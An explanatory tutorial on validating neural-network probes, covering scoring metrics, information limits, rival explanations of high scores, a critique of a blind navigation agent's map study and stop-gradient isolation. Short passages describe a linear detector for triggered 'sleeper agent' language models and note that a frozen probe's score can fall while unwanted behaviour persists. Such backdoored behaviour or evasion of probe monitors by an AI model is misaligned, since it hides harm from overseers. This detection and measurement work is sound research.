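# How to validate probes of neural network representations

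## What a probe is and what its score can mean

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers train probes to find out what a network represents, such as whether a language model represents the truth of a statement or whether a robot's memory holds the layout of the room around it. The method takes little compute and works on almost any network. Its scores are easy to over-interpret, because several quite different situations could produce the same score. If a probe sorts true statements from false ones with 95 per cent accuracy, the network has not necessarily learned to tell them apart.

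### From activations to a score

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by the layer's weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the resulting list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with the input. A representation is the list of activations that a researcher records at one layer and one moment, such as after a given word of a text or after a robot's hundredth step. It is a vector h with anywhere from a dozen to several thousand entries.

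Suppose someone wants to know whether a language model's representations distinguish true statements about capital cities from false ones. The work has five steps:

1. Run the system, meaning the network under study, on a few thousand statements with its weights frozen.
2. Store one vector per statement, always from the same layer and position, such as the middle layer at the full stop.
3. Attach a label to each vector from a source outside the system, here an atlas.
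4. Train a classifier on part of the data to predict the label from the vector alone.
5. Score the classifier on the part held back.

The usual classifier is the linear probe, p = softmax(Ah + b). The matrix A has one row for each possible label, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts A and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of the negative log of the probability given to the correct label. With two labels, such as true and false, a linear probe divides the space of vectors with a flat boundary and assigns one label to each side.

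A probe with one hidden layer computes p = softmax(A₂σ(A₁h + b₁) + b₂), where σ is a nonlinear function, commonly one that sets negative numbers to zero. Its decision boundary can bend. If two coordinates of h had the same sign for true statements and opposite signs for false ones, no flat boundary would separate the two cases, but a probe with a hidden layer could.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name and the linear form in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They attached a probe after each block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each one to predict the category of the picture. The error fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 after the last block, with almost no increases along the way.

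Language researchers developed the same method independently. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a survey of the field, traces it to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used such classifiers to study how networks do arithmetic. Their networks read expressions such as "(10 − (5 + 3))" one symbol at a time and learned to give the result. A network could keep a running total, in which case its memory should hold 2 after it reads the 3. Or it could work out the inner bracket first, in which case its memory should hold 8 at that point, with the 10 stored for later. Classifiers trained to predict each of these quantities from the network's 15 hidden units gave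 more support to a strategy close to the running total.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

A probe's score can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose a probe estimates from a robot's memory whether a door is locked, and is tested on ten held-out cases. Two doors are locked, and the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.4 for them. The other eight are unlocked, and it outputs 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The probe answers "locked" when its output is above 0.5.

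Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The probe labels one of the two locked doors "unlocked" and one of the eight unlocked doors "locked", so its accuracy is 8/10. A probe that ignored the memory and always answered "unlocked" would also get 8/10. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of correct answers within each class. The first probe is right on 1/2 of the locked doors and 7/8 of the unlocked doors, so its balanced accuracy is 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the probe that always answers "unlocked".

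AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. Two locked and eight unlocked doors make 16 pairs. The locked door at 0.9 scores higher than all eight unlocked doors. The locked door at 0.4 scores higher than six, ties with one and scores lower than one. The AUROC is therefore 14.5 out of 16, or 0.91.

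The probe therefore ranks the doors much better than its balanced accuracy suggests, because the threshold is poorly chosen. At a threshold of 0.35, balanced accuracy would rise to 0.88, while plain accuracy would stay at 8/10. However, the threshold has to be chosen using other data, because choosing it on the test cases makes the test invalid. AUROC doesn't account for how rare positives are, so a monitor with a high AUROC may still raise mostly false alarms if one case in a thousand is positive.

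### Why "the information is there" is a weak claim

A good score often proves that the representation contains information about the property, but this was often known before anyone trained a probe.

Information theory measures what one variable discloses about another by their mutual information. For a label T and a representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

the uncertainty about the label beforehand minus the uncertainty left once the representation is known. A system with fixed weights computes R from its input X, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

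I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X).

No layer can hold more information about the label than the input does. For an agent with a memory, the input has to include everything the agent has observed so far. The limit applies even to a property like truth, although a sentence such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" doesn't include the evidence needed to check it. Each such sentence has one truth value, so the sentence determines its label in the information-theoretic sense, whether or not any reader could work it out.

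The inequality becomes an equality when the representation is lossless, meaning that no two inputs produce the same vectors. The input can then be reconstructed from the representation, so the representation determines everything the input determines. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its context. They concluded that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself.

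Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that no two sentences share their vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved a similar property for decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture of text-generating models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). If the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and training proceeds by ordinary gradient descent, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final vector. They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small without an error.

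The proof covers networks with random weights as well as trained ones. So the claim that a language model's layer "contains information about truth" is equally true of the raw text and of an untrained network. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave image and music models as an open problem. Image networks that pool pixels and agents with small memories may discard much of their input. For these systems, a successful probe at least shows that information about the property was kept.

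Representations differ in how easily a probe can extract the information they contain. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader with limited computation learns nothing from them. Decryption makes much of this information usable without adding any in the standard sense. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same reasoning to any transformation of a dataset. This reasoning also explains how the linear probe's error in the ResNet-50 result could fall by two thirds from the pixels to the last block, even though information about the category cannot increase along the way.

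A probe's score mixes the two quantities. Its cross-entropy on new data equals H(T | R) plus a non-negative term for how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. H(T) minus the cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the information, and a poor probe gives a loose bound. For example, Pimentel and colleagues measured 3.03 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech of Turkish words. A probe trained on BERT's vectors reduced this to 0.36 bits, while one trained on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, reduced it to 0.23. On their assumptions, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information about part of speech as the word alone, because the word can be recovered from them. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the BERT probe's worse result to the difficulty of learning to extract the information from a finite training set.

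For this reason, "decodable" is a more useful word than "present", provided the kind of probe and the baseline are specified. A property is decodable if that kind of probe can predict it from the representation better than the baseline does.

### Decodable, learned, used

The weakest claim a probing study can make is that a property is decodable from a representation. A stronger claim is that training made the property decodable, so the result reflects something the system learned. The strongest is that the system uses the property, meaning its behaviour depends on the same information the probe picks up.

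Much of what a probe can decode may not have been learned in training. Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random. The probe's test error was 8 per cent at the input and 2 per cent at a later layer. The random layers had made the digits easier to tell apart, and a researcher who probed only the trained network might have credited training with the whole improvement.

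A model may learn a property without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, points out that a representation can carry leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. It lists "the property is encoded" among the claims a probe can support and "the model uses it" among those it cannot. Showing that the model uses a property requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the representation made to see whether behaviour changes. Belinkov observes that early probing work largely assumed use, and that papers described success as "quality", "readability" or "usability" without saying exactly what they meant. The confusion persists, and recent work still addresses it. Barez and colleagues tabulate appropriate and inappropriate uses of probes, and Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, offers a framework that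 separates what a model represents about possible futures, how it computes them and whether they guide its choice.

Some uses of a probe don't require the strongest claim about it. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off hidden harmful behavior. The detector's direction is the average difference between activations on contrasting pairs of prompts (a question about doing something dangerous, answered yes or no), and its score is how far new activations lie along that direction. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. For this kind of monitoring, the information must remain decodable on new inputs, but it matters much less whether the model itself relies on that direction.

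### Rival explanations of a high score

Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends on the original model and its training data, but also on the probe and its training data. A good score can therefore have many explanations other than that the model's representations encode the property being probed.

| Rival explanation | How it produces the score | Check |
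|---|---|---|
| The probe shaped the system | The probe's training signal flowed back into the system's weights and made the property easier to read | Freeze the system, or put a stop-gradient (which blocks the signal's way back) between system and probe |
| Test data leaked | Near-copies of the training vectors, from the same episode or scene, sit in the test set | Use a grouped split, which keeps each episode or scene on one side |
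| A shortcut predicts the label | Length, format or position goes along with the property in this dataset | Balance the data, or test where shortcut and property come apart |
| Selection of episodes distorted the sample | Only some attempts, such as the successful ones, entered the dataset | Include the failures and report results by outcome |
| The input or the architecture suffices | The raw input, or an untrained network's activations, predicts the label about as well | Run the same probe on those baselines |
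| The probe learned the task itself | The probe had enough capacity and data to memorise or work out the labels | Train it on a control task with random labels |

Leakage can make a score worthless, because the probe may fail on any truly new case. If the input alone is enough for a probe to succeed, the property is still decodable from the representation, but the score is no longer a reason to credit the system's training.

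Shortcuts are the hardest to list in advance because they depend on the dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) contains a recent example. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when it is patched, or copied, into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore trained comparison probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. At the layers they concentrated on, all 50 real probes beat their comparisons by a margin that position could not explain, averaging 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

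Sion found a subtler case when he used probes to look for the route that a language model had not chosen in a small symbolic world. In an exploratory version of the test, anything that could identify the chosen candidate could find the other by elimination. An earlier version showed why a baseline is useful. The probe scored 0.020 on matched pairs, while a predictor given only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195.

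Researchers dispute the last row of the table. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) objected to the thermometer comparison and instead compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on the material. They therefore introduced a control task, which a probe can solve only by learning it itself, and a measure called selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. Pimentel and colleagues replied that "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" are a false dichotomy. A probe can learn to predict the label from a vector only if the vector carries information about the label, so on their account the best probe is the most accurate one.

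The reply is correct about information, but it applies too broadly, since by the same reasoning the raw text of a sentence encodes its grammar. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe yields insight into language but none into the representation. They recommend that researchers study ease of extraction instead. Hewitt and Liang's worry then applies again, because judging ease of extraction requires considering how much the probe itself contributed to the result.

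## A blind navigation agent's memory, worked through

Most of the checks in that table come up in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, a study of simulated robots. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network that learns only to reach a goal also builds a map of its surroundings in its memory, and concluded that it does. The study includes some unusually good comparisons but lacks others.

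### The agent

The task is PointGoal navigation. An agent starts in an unfamiliar house, a 3D scan of a real building, and has to reach a point whose coordinates it receives relative to its starting position. At each step it can move 25 cm forward, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

The agent has no camera or touch sensor. Its inputs are the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, a signal that shrinks close to the goal, and its previous action. A wall therefore affects these inputs only when it makes a forward step shorter than usual.

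The agent's memory is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a vector from step to step and updates it with each new input. The vector has 3,072 entries and starts at zero in every episode (one complete attempt at a task). Wijmans and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning for about 2 billion steps in 483 scenes. The agent received a reward for getting closer to the goal, a bonus for success and a tiny penalty for each step. Nothing in the reward or the architecture involves maps.

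They then tested it on 1,008 episodes in 18 new houses, and it reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of them. To measure how direct its paths were, they used SPL, or success weighted by path length, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, define over N episodes as

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice the necessary distance has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that takes the shortest path in half of its episodes and fails in the rest. (The formula in the appendix of Wijmans and colleagues has "min" in place of "max". This must be a misprint, because with "min" every success would count as at least 1 and SPL could never be lower than the success rate.)

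The blind agent's SPL was 62.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Wijmans and colleagues compared it with a simple programmed "bug" that heads straight for the goal and follows the wall whenever it hits one. The bug was told whether left or right was the better way round and always arrived, but its SPL was only 46. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger dataset, had reached an SPL of 83.0 and a success rate of 94.0 per cent.

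The blind agent can't have memorised the test houses during training. In a side experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. These agents learned the shortest routes and always succeeded in that house, but never in a new one. So if the main agent has information about the layout of a test house, it collected that information during the episode.

### A second agent as the probe

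The probes described so far are classifiers. Here the main probe is a second navigation agent with the same design as the first, and the experiment works as follows:

1. The first agent walks from a start S to a target T, and the researchers save its final memory.
2. They place the second agent at S, with the heading that the first agent had on arrival at T, and load the saved memory into it.
3. The second agent has to walk to T. In another version it starts at T and has to walk back to S.
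4. Reinforcement learning trains the second agent on many such episodes. No gradients or rewards pass back to the first agent, so its memory cannot adapt to the probe.

The second agent reached an SPL of 85.0 in the test houses, versus 62.9 for the first. It did about as well on the way back. The houses were new to both agents, so all of the second agent's initial information about the layout came from the saved memory.

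However, the 22-point gain overstates what the memory contributed. Wijmans and colleagues left 50 of the 1,008 episodes out of the second agent's average because the first agent never reached the goal in them, but the first agent's average counts them as zeros. The second agent also had its own training run. A fair comparison needs other probes with the same training and exclusions, and the study has two groups of them. One group started with a memory of all zeros, and the other started with the memory of an untrained network, which had random weights and received the inputs from the trained agent's path.

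Probes given the trained agent's memory beat those given an empty memory or an untrained network's memory by 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success. The untrained network's memory was no more useful than an empty one. By subtraction, the comparison probes had an SPL of about 72, nine points above the first agent, without any useful memory. The trained agent's memory therefore accounts for 13 of the roughly 22 points by which its probes beat the first agent.

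The probes given an empty memory had the same capacity and training but nothing to read, so they rule out the explanation that the probe learned the task itself. The untrained network rules out the architecture as an explanation. Both networks also took in the same path, so the 13-point difference can't be due to the trained agent having walked a more informative route. This is good evidence that training made the memory useful, but the random network may still have held the information about the path in a form the probe could not learn to extract.

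Neither group tests whether the raw input would have been enough, because no probe received a plain list of the positions the first agent had visited. Such a probe might have matched or beaten 85.0. The trained memory would still be useful in that case, but the result would give no reason to think it holds more than a compressed log of the trip.

Wijmans and colleagues have evidence that the second agent, the probe, didn't simply retrace the first agent's steps. They marked detours by hand in 216 episodes, counting any stretch that roughly formed a loop. About 62 per cent of the episodes had at least one, and the average detour was 8.23 metres long. They then measured how far the first agent's path strayed from the probe's, and subtracted how far the probe's path strayed from the first agent's. This difference is large when the probe leaves out detours. It was 0.52 for probes with the trained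 memory and 0.21 and 0.23 for the two comparison groups.

They also argue that the memory supports inferences about places the first agent never visited. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the probe's path lay on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first agent's path, or 0.55 metres on the return trip. These distances are small, since one step forward covers 0.25 metres, but the probe may have taken some real shortcuts across rooms that the averages don't show.

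A memory of the route with the loops removed would explain most of this. It would let a probe skip detours, cut corners a little and walk back the way the first agent came. Sending the probe to a third place, away from the path, could distinguish such a route from a map, but the experiments only use S and T. Wijmans and colleagues define a map loosely, as a spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They acknowledge that their results don't fully meet the stricter definition of a "cognitive map" by O'Keefe and Nadel, who studied animal navigation. That definition requires an agent to be able to reach a goal from any starting point, without being told where it is starting.

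### Decoding a floor plan

A more direct way to look for a map is to train a network to produce one from the memory. Wijmans and colleagues built a decoder that takes the 3,072 numbers and outputs a grid of 96 by 96 cells, each marked free or blocked. They trained it on memories from 30 moments in each training episode and tested it on the final memories of 5,000 episodes in new houses. They required predictions only within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Again, no gradients flowed back into the agent.

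The score is intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover together. It averaged 32.5 per cent for the trained agent's memory and 12.5 per cent for the untrained network's. If two regions are the same size, a score of 32.5 per cent means that just under half of each lies inside the other, so the predicted floor plan is rough, though much better than the untrained network's.

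The researchers used the same validation set of houses to decide when to stop training the decoder and to score it, which can inflate the score slightly. This bias is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, since the decoder for the untrained network presumably had the same advantage.

It is harder to say how much of the map is in the memory and how much the decoder adds. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, even though the agent had never touched that second wall. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder needs general knowledge of how houses are built to do this, and call the memory "necessary but not sufficient".

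This problem is more serious because the agent's memory also contains a record of the particular trip. Another of their decoders predicts the agent's earlier positions from that memory, and for positions 100 steps back it was off by 1.0 metre on average. The same kind of decoder, trained on memories from the wrong episodes so that it could learn only what typical paths look like, was off by 3.2 metres. A decoder that can recover the path and has learned how wide corridors usually are could draw a fair floor plan even if the agent had never represented a wall. The study doesn't include a decoder trained on the raw path, which would show how good such a floor plan could be.

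The position decoder made larger errors for places on detours, and Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets these places. This fits with the probe's tendency to skip detours. But places on detours may also be harder to predict, so the errors alone don't prove that the agent has forgotten them.

### The sighted agents

The same decoding procedure gave an unclear result for agents with a depth camera. The trained network scored lower than the untrained one on overlap (40.1 per cent to 42.9) but higher on balanced accuracy over free and blocked cells (61.8 per cent to 53.1). Wijmans and colleagues say this is not convincing evidence either way.

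The two measures can disagree. Suppose 45 of 100 cells are free. A decoder that marks every cell as free has an overlap of 45 per cent but a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, which is chance. A second decoder marks 25 cells as free and is right about 20 of them. Its overlap is 20/50, or 40 per cent, and its balanced accuracy is 68 per cent. The first decoder has the higher overlap even though only the second has learned anything about the layout.

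This matters for the blind agent too, because its 32.5 per cent is an overlap score reported without a balanced accuracy. The untrained sighted network shows that a decoder can reach 42.9 per cent overlap while barely beating chance on balanced accuracy. The two overlap scores come from different test houses, so they can't be compared directly, but it would help to know the overlap for a decoder that marks every cell near the path as free. The 20-point gap between the trained and untrained blind networks is more informative than the 32.5 per cent alone.

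Wijmans and colleagues suggest that sighted agents don't need a detailed map because they can see the way as they go, and that they may store something sparser, such as a network of connected places. The researchers could not run the second-agent experiment on sighted agents, because these already take nearly the shortest path and a second agent could hardly improve on it.

Later work has decoded maps from sighted agents, but only of the immediate surroundings. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, trained a probe to predict a map of the 3 by 3 metres around a robot from its memory. In a real building, the predictions matched the true layout well, even near doors and glass walls, but the errors were large in the area that the robot's range sensors could not cover. Because the memory takes in a new range scan at every step,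 this pattern suggests that the probe was largely reading recent scans. The probe did not test whether a sighted agent keeps a map of rooms it has left.

### The collision classifier

The study's highest score has the weakest comparison. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell from the agent's memory whether its last action had led to a collision. The classifier was right 98 per cent of the time on data from new houses, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The researchers conclude that the agent "has learned a collision sensor".

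Random guessing is a fair baseline only if about half of the steps are collisions, and the paper doesn't report the proportion. If collisions are rare, always answering "no collision" would score far above 50 per cent, just as always answering "unlocked" did with the robot's doors.

The agent's inputs also contain enough information to detect nearly every collision. The simulation has no noise in its movements or sensors, so a forward step normally covers exactly 25 cm, and a shorter one indicates a collision. To check the distance, the network needs its last action and its current and previous positions, so it only has to remember the previous position for one step.

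The result still isn't trivial, because the distance between two points is not a linear function of their coordinates, so a linear classifier on the raw readings might do poorly. Training may well have turned the readings into a form that a linear classifier can use, which would be a real finding. To show this, the researchers would have needed to run the same classifier on the raw readings and on an untrained network's memory. They used untrained memories in the other two main experiments but report no score for one here.

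To find the units that carry the information, they also retrained the classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and kept the ten units with the largest weights. These ten, out of 3,072, were enough for 96 per cent accuracy. A plot of their activity showed four clusters: one for collisions, one for free forward steps and two for turns. The agent receives its last action as an input, so it could separate turns from forward steps without learning anything about space. Only separating collisions from free forward steps required it to combine readings over time.

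### Whether the agent uses a map

Wijmans and colleagues showed without a probe that the agent relies on old observations. At each step, they rebuilt its memory from zero using only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until k was about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

Cutting the memory puts the agent in a situation it never encountered in training, which could account for some of the damage. The researchers therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory length from the start. These did better than the agent whose memory was cut to the same length, but even with 256 steps of memory, the longest that was practical to train, they did worse than an agent with unlimited memory. Janny and colleagues found a similar dependence in their real robot. When they erased its memory every three seconds,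 its success rate fell from 100 to 75 per cent, and it got stuck because it no longer had a record of where it had been.

These experiments show that the agents use their memories, but not that they use a map. A blind agent trying to get round an obstacle could benefit from a record of which side it has already tried, without any floor plan. The second agent does use the layout information in the memory, but it could have learned to do so during its own reinforcement learning. To show that the first agent navigates by a map, someone would have to change the map in its memory, for example by adding a wall across an open corridor, and see whether the agent takes another route.

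## Keeping the probe out of the system's training

Wijmans and colleagues did not let gradients or rewards pass from their probes back to the agent. Without this precaution, a probe can create the property it then detects. This risk is greatest when researchers train the probe and the system at the same time, which they often do because it saves a second round of training and lets them see how a property develops.

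### How a probe's gradient changes the system

Let θ be the system's weights and φ the probe's weights. The system turns an input x into a representation h = f(x; θ), and the probe predicts a label from h. If a programmer simply adds the two losses together, gradient descent with step size η makes these updates:

θ ← θ − η [∂L_system/∂θ + (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ ∂L_probe/∂h]

φ ← φ − η ∂L_probe/∂φ

The second term in the brackets is the probe's gradient. Moving h in the direction ∂L_probe/∂h increases the probe's error, and (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ converts this into a direction for the weights. Each step therefore moves the system's weights towards values that make the label easier to predict, even if the label is useless for the system's own task.

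A stop-gradient, written sg[h], has the same value as h, but its derivative counts as zero. If the probe receives sg[h] instead of h, the updates become:

θ ← θ − η ∂L_system/∂θ

φ ← φ − η ∂L_probe/∂φ

The probe learns exactly as before, but the system now follows only its own loss.

A system with one weight shows the difference. Suppose an agent's representation is the single number h = wx, where x is 1 if a door is locked and −1 if it is unlocked. The lock is irrelevant to the agent's task, and the agent's loss is h²/2, or w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. The probe guesses that x equals h (its own weight stays at 1 to keep the arithmetic short), so its loss is (h − x)²/2, or (w − 1)²/2. The gradient with respect to w is w for the agent's loss and w − 1 for the probe's. Starting from w = 0.2 with η = 0.1, one step gives:

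- with the stop-gradient, w = 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.18
- without it, w = 0.2 − 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.26

With the stop-gradient, w keeps shrinking towards 0, and the probe's output approaches 0 for both kinds of door. Without it, w settles at 0.5, where the two gradients cancel. The probe then outputs 0.5 for locked doors and −0.5 for unlocked ones, so the sign is always correct. The agent's own loss is 0.125 instead of 0. Training the probe has put information about the lock into the representation and made the agent slightly worse at its task.

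Alain and Bengio mention that a stop-gradient or separate management of the probe's parameters can keep the probe from affecting the system's training. In common software, giving the probe its own optimiser isn't enough if the programmer backpropagates the sum of the two losses, because the probe's gradient is still added to the system's.

A stop-gradient in the code doesn't necessarily isolate the probe, because many systems use one inside their own loss. For example, some image models learn by matching the representations of two versions of a picture, which they could do trivially by giving every picture the same representation. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) analyses how a stop-gradient on the branch that processes one of the versions helps to prevent this.

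Researchers sometimes deliberately train a system on the property they probe for. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), linear probes decoded the state of a Rubik's cube better from models whose pretraining explicitly included that state. This may be a good way to build a system, but the probe's score then partly reflects the labels the system trained on. A probe used as a training target generally stops being independent evidence. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that the score of a frozen probe can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists.

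In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), some maze agents were trained partly by predicting the depth of the scene in front of them. A linear classifier also predicted each agent's location from its activations, but its gradient did not reach the agent. In one maze where the goal moved between episodes, the classifier was right 85.5 per cent of the time for an agent with a depth loss and 51.1 per cent for a simpler recurrent agent. The location labels therefore can't have caused this gap by training the agents. The depth loss may have caused it, but the agent with that loss also had a second recurrent layer and received its velocity, last action and last reward as inputs.

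### A question-answering probe behind a stop-gradient

Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) asked in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* whether agents that learn only to explore a room also pick up facts about the objects in it. The simulated room is L-shaped and contains up to 20 objects, chosen at random in each episode from 50 shapes (such as chairs, teddies and bathtubs) and 10 colours. The agent moves for 900 steps and sees a small first-person image at each one. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it visits each object, and once it has visited them all, it can collect the rewards again.

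The researchers compared three agents with the same kind of recurrent memory:

- The plain agent learned from the exploration reward alone.
- The contrastive agent also learned to predict. An extra network started from the agent's memory, took in the agent's next actions and ran up to 16 steps ahead. A classifier then had to use its output to tell the true future picture from decoys.
- The SimCore agent had the same kind of extra network, but used it to generate the pixels of the future picture.

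Gradients from the prediction losses did flow into the agents, because prediction was part of the training under study. The probe was a separate decoder behind a stop-gradient. It started from the agent's memory, read a question such as "What shape is the red object?" and gave a one-word answer. Das and colleagues scored the answer at the last step of the episode, when the object might be out of sight.

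They added two agents for comparison. A question-only agent received blank pictures, so it could succeed only by exploiting biases in the questions. Another agent, "No SG", had no stop-gradient, so it learned from the answers to the questions as well as from exploring. The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and for four of the nine question types.

| Agent | Overall | Shape | Colour | Whether an object exists | Colour of an object near another |
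|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 29 | 4 | 10 | 63 | 9 |
| Plain | 31 | 4 | 10 | 54 | 9 |
| Contrastive | 32 | 6 | 8 | 64 | 10 |
| SimCore | 60 | 72 | 81 | 72 | 59 |
| No SG | 63 | 96 | 81 | 60 | 72 |

The results on the shape question show how much the stop-gradient matters. The decoder answered correctly 4 per cent of the time with the plain agent and 96 per cent with the agent that also trained on the questions. If Das and colleagues had let the gradient through everywhere, they might have concluded that exploring a room teaches an agent the shapes of the objects in it. The SimCore agent's 72 per cent is much better evidence of what an agent learns without the questions, because no gradient from the answers reached that agent.

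Better exploration alone is unlikely to explain SimCore's result. The SimCore agent did explore better than the plain one, which might have given it more to remember. But all the agents that could see visited every object more than once on average, and the contrastive agent scored only 6 per cent on shape even though it also collected more reward than the plain agent.

Das and colleagues describe the No SG agent as an upper bound, but SimCore scored higher on whether an object exists, at 72 per cent to 60. They suggest that the No SG agent had to trade off several losses. Its scores are better treated as a rough guide to how learnable each question is. They also write that all agents beat the question-only baseline. This is true of the overall averages, but the plain agent did worse than the baseline on existence. On the two counting questions, the plain agent scored 34 and 38 per cent, compared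 with 24 per cent on both for the baseline, so its memory may contain some information about the number of objects.

A more powerful decoder might have found more. Das and colleagues varied the number of steps the decoder could take before it answered. SimCore's accuracy rose up to 12 steps and then fell, while the plain agent stayed at chance throughout. Although the contrastive agent failed on the questions, it had learned something about the room, since another decoder could reconstruct a top-down view of the room from its memory with a lower error than from the plain agent's memory.

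The decoder could also have memorised which shapes tend to go with which colours. To test this, Das and colleagues kept some combinations out of its training questions. For example, the decoder never trained on a question whose answer was a blue table, but it did train on blue cars and green tables. With SimCore's memory, the decoder still scored well above chance and above all the baselines on the new combinations, though somewhat below its training accuracy (they report this result only as a graph). This is good evidence that the decoder handles colour and shape separately, but Das and colleagues consider it only circumstantial evidence that the agent's memory does so too.

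They repeated the experiment in a different simulator, with a rectangular room, six objects per episode and questions about colour. They kept the same training settings. SimCore again did best, and the other two agents performed about equally.

### Channels that a stop-gradient leaves open

**Rewards.** A reward reaches the system as a number, so a stop-gradient doesn't block it. If an agent received a bonus whenever the decoder answered correctly, reinforcement learning would favour any behaviour that made the answers easier to decode, such as ending each episode in front of the red object. Das and colleagues write in their appendix that the environment provides the correct answer "instead of the reward to the agent", which is worrying because the agent's previous reward is one of its inputs. If the answer had reached the agent this way, the plain agent could have passed it on to the decoder.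 That agent scored 4 per cent on shape, which suggests that this didn't happen.

**Shared scenes.** A system may have trained in the same places where the researchers test the probe. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, an agent with no memory at all had a location accuracy of 64.3 per cent in a maze whose layout never changed. The paper suggests that this agent had memorised the maze in its weights. Such a score is real, but it says little about whether an agent can work out where it is in a new place. Wijmans and colleagues avoided the problem by testing their decoders in houses that were new to both the agent and the decoder. (The probe's own training and test data also need to be separate, which is a different matter.)

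**Selection by probe score.** Researchers can also bring the labels into a system's training by keeping the version with the best probe score. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) recommends using probes this way to design better systems. The researchers trained image encoders on recorded Atari games, froze them and trained linear classifiers to detect whether a reward occurred in a given frame. Across five designs, the classifiers scored from 52.7 to 67.5 out of 100. These scores correlated strongly with how well agents later played using the encoders, and producing them took up to 600 times less computation than training the agents. This is a sensible way to choose an encoder, but the best design's score of 67.5 can't show how well such encoders usually represent reward, because the researchers were looking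 for a design that scored well.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score also tends to overstate that score. Suppose ten checkpoints of a system are equally good, and each measured score has independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh data removes this bias, although the checkpoint may still be unusually easy to decode for that system. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports the lowest test error that a probe reached at any point in training, openly labels this an "oracle estimate" and confirms that the final checkpoint leads to the same qualitative conclusions.

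A high probe score may not identify the best system. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four models on a task called PushT, using linear probes to predict the state of the world. The probes' R², the share of the variation in a quantity that they predict, differed by less than 0.03 across the models, but success on the task ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent.

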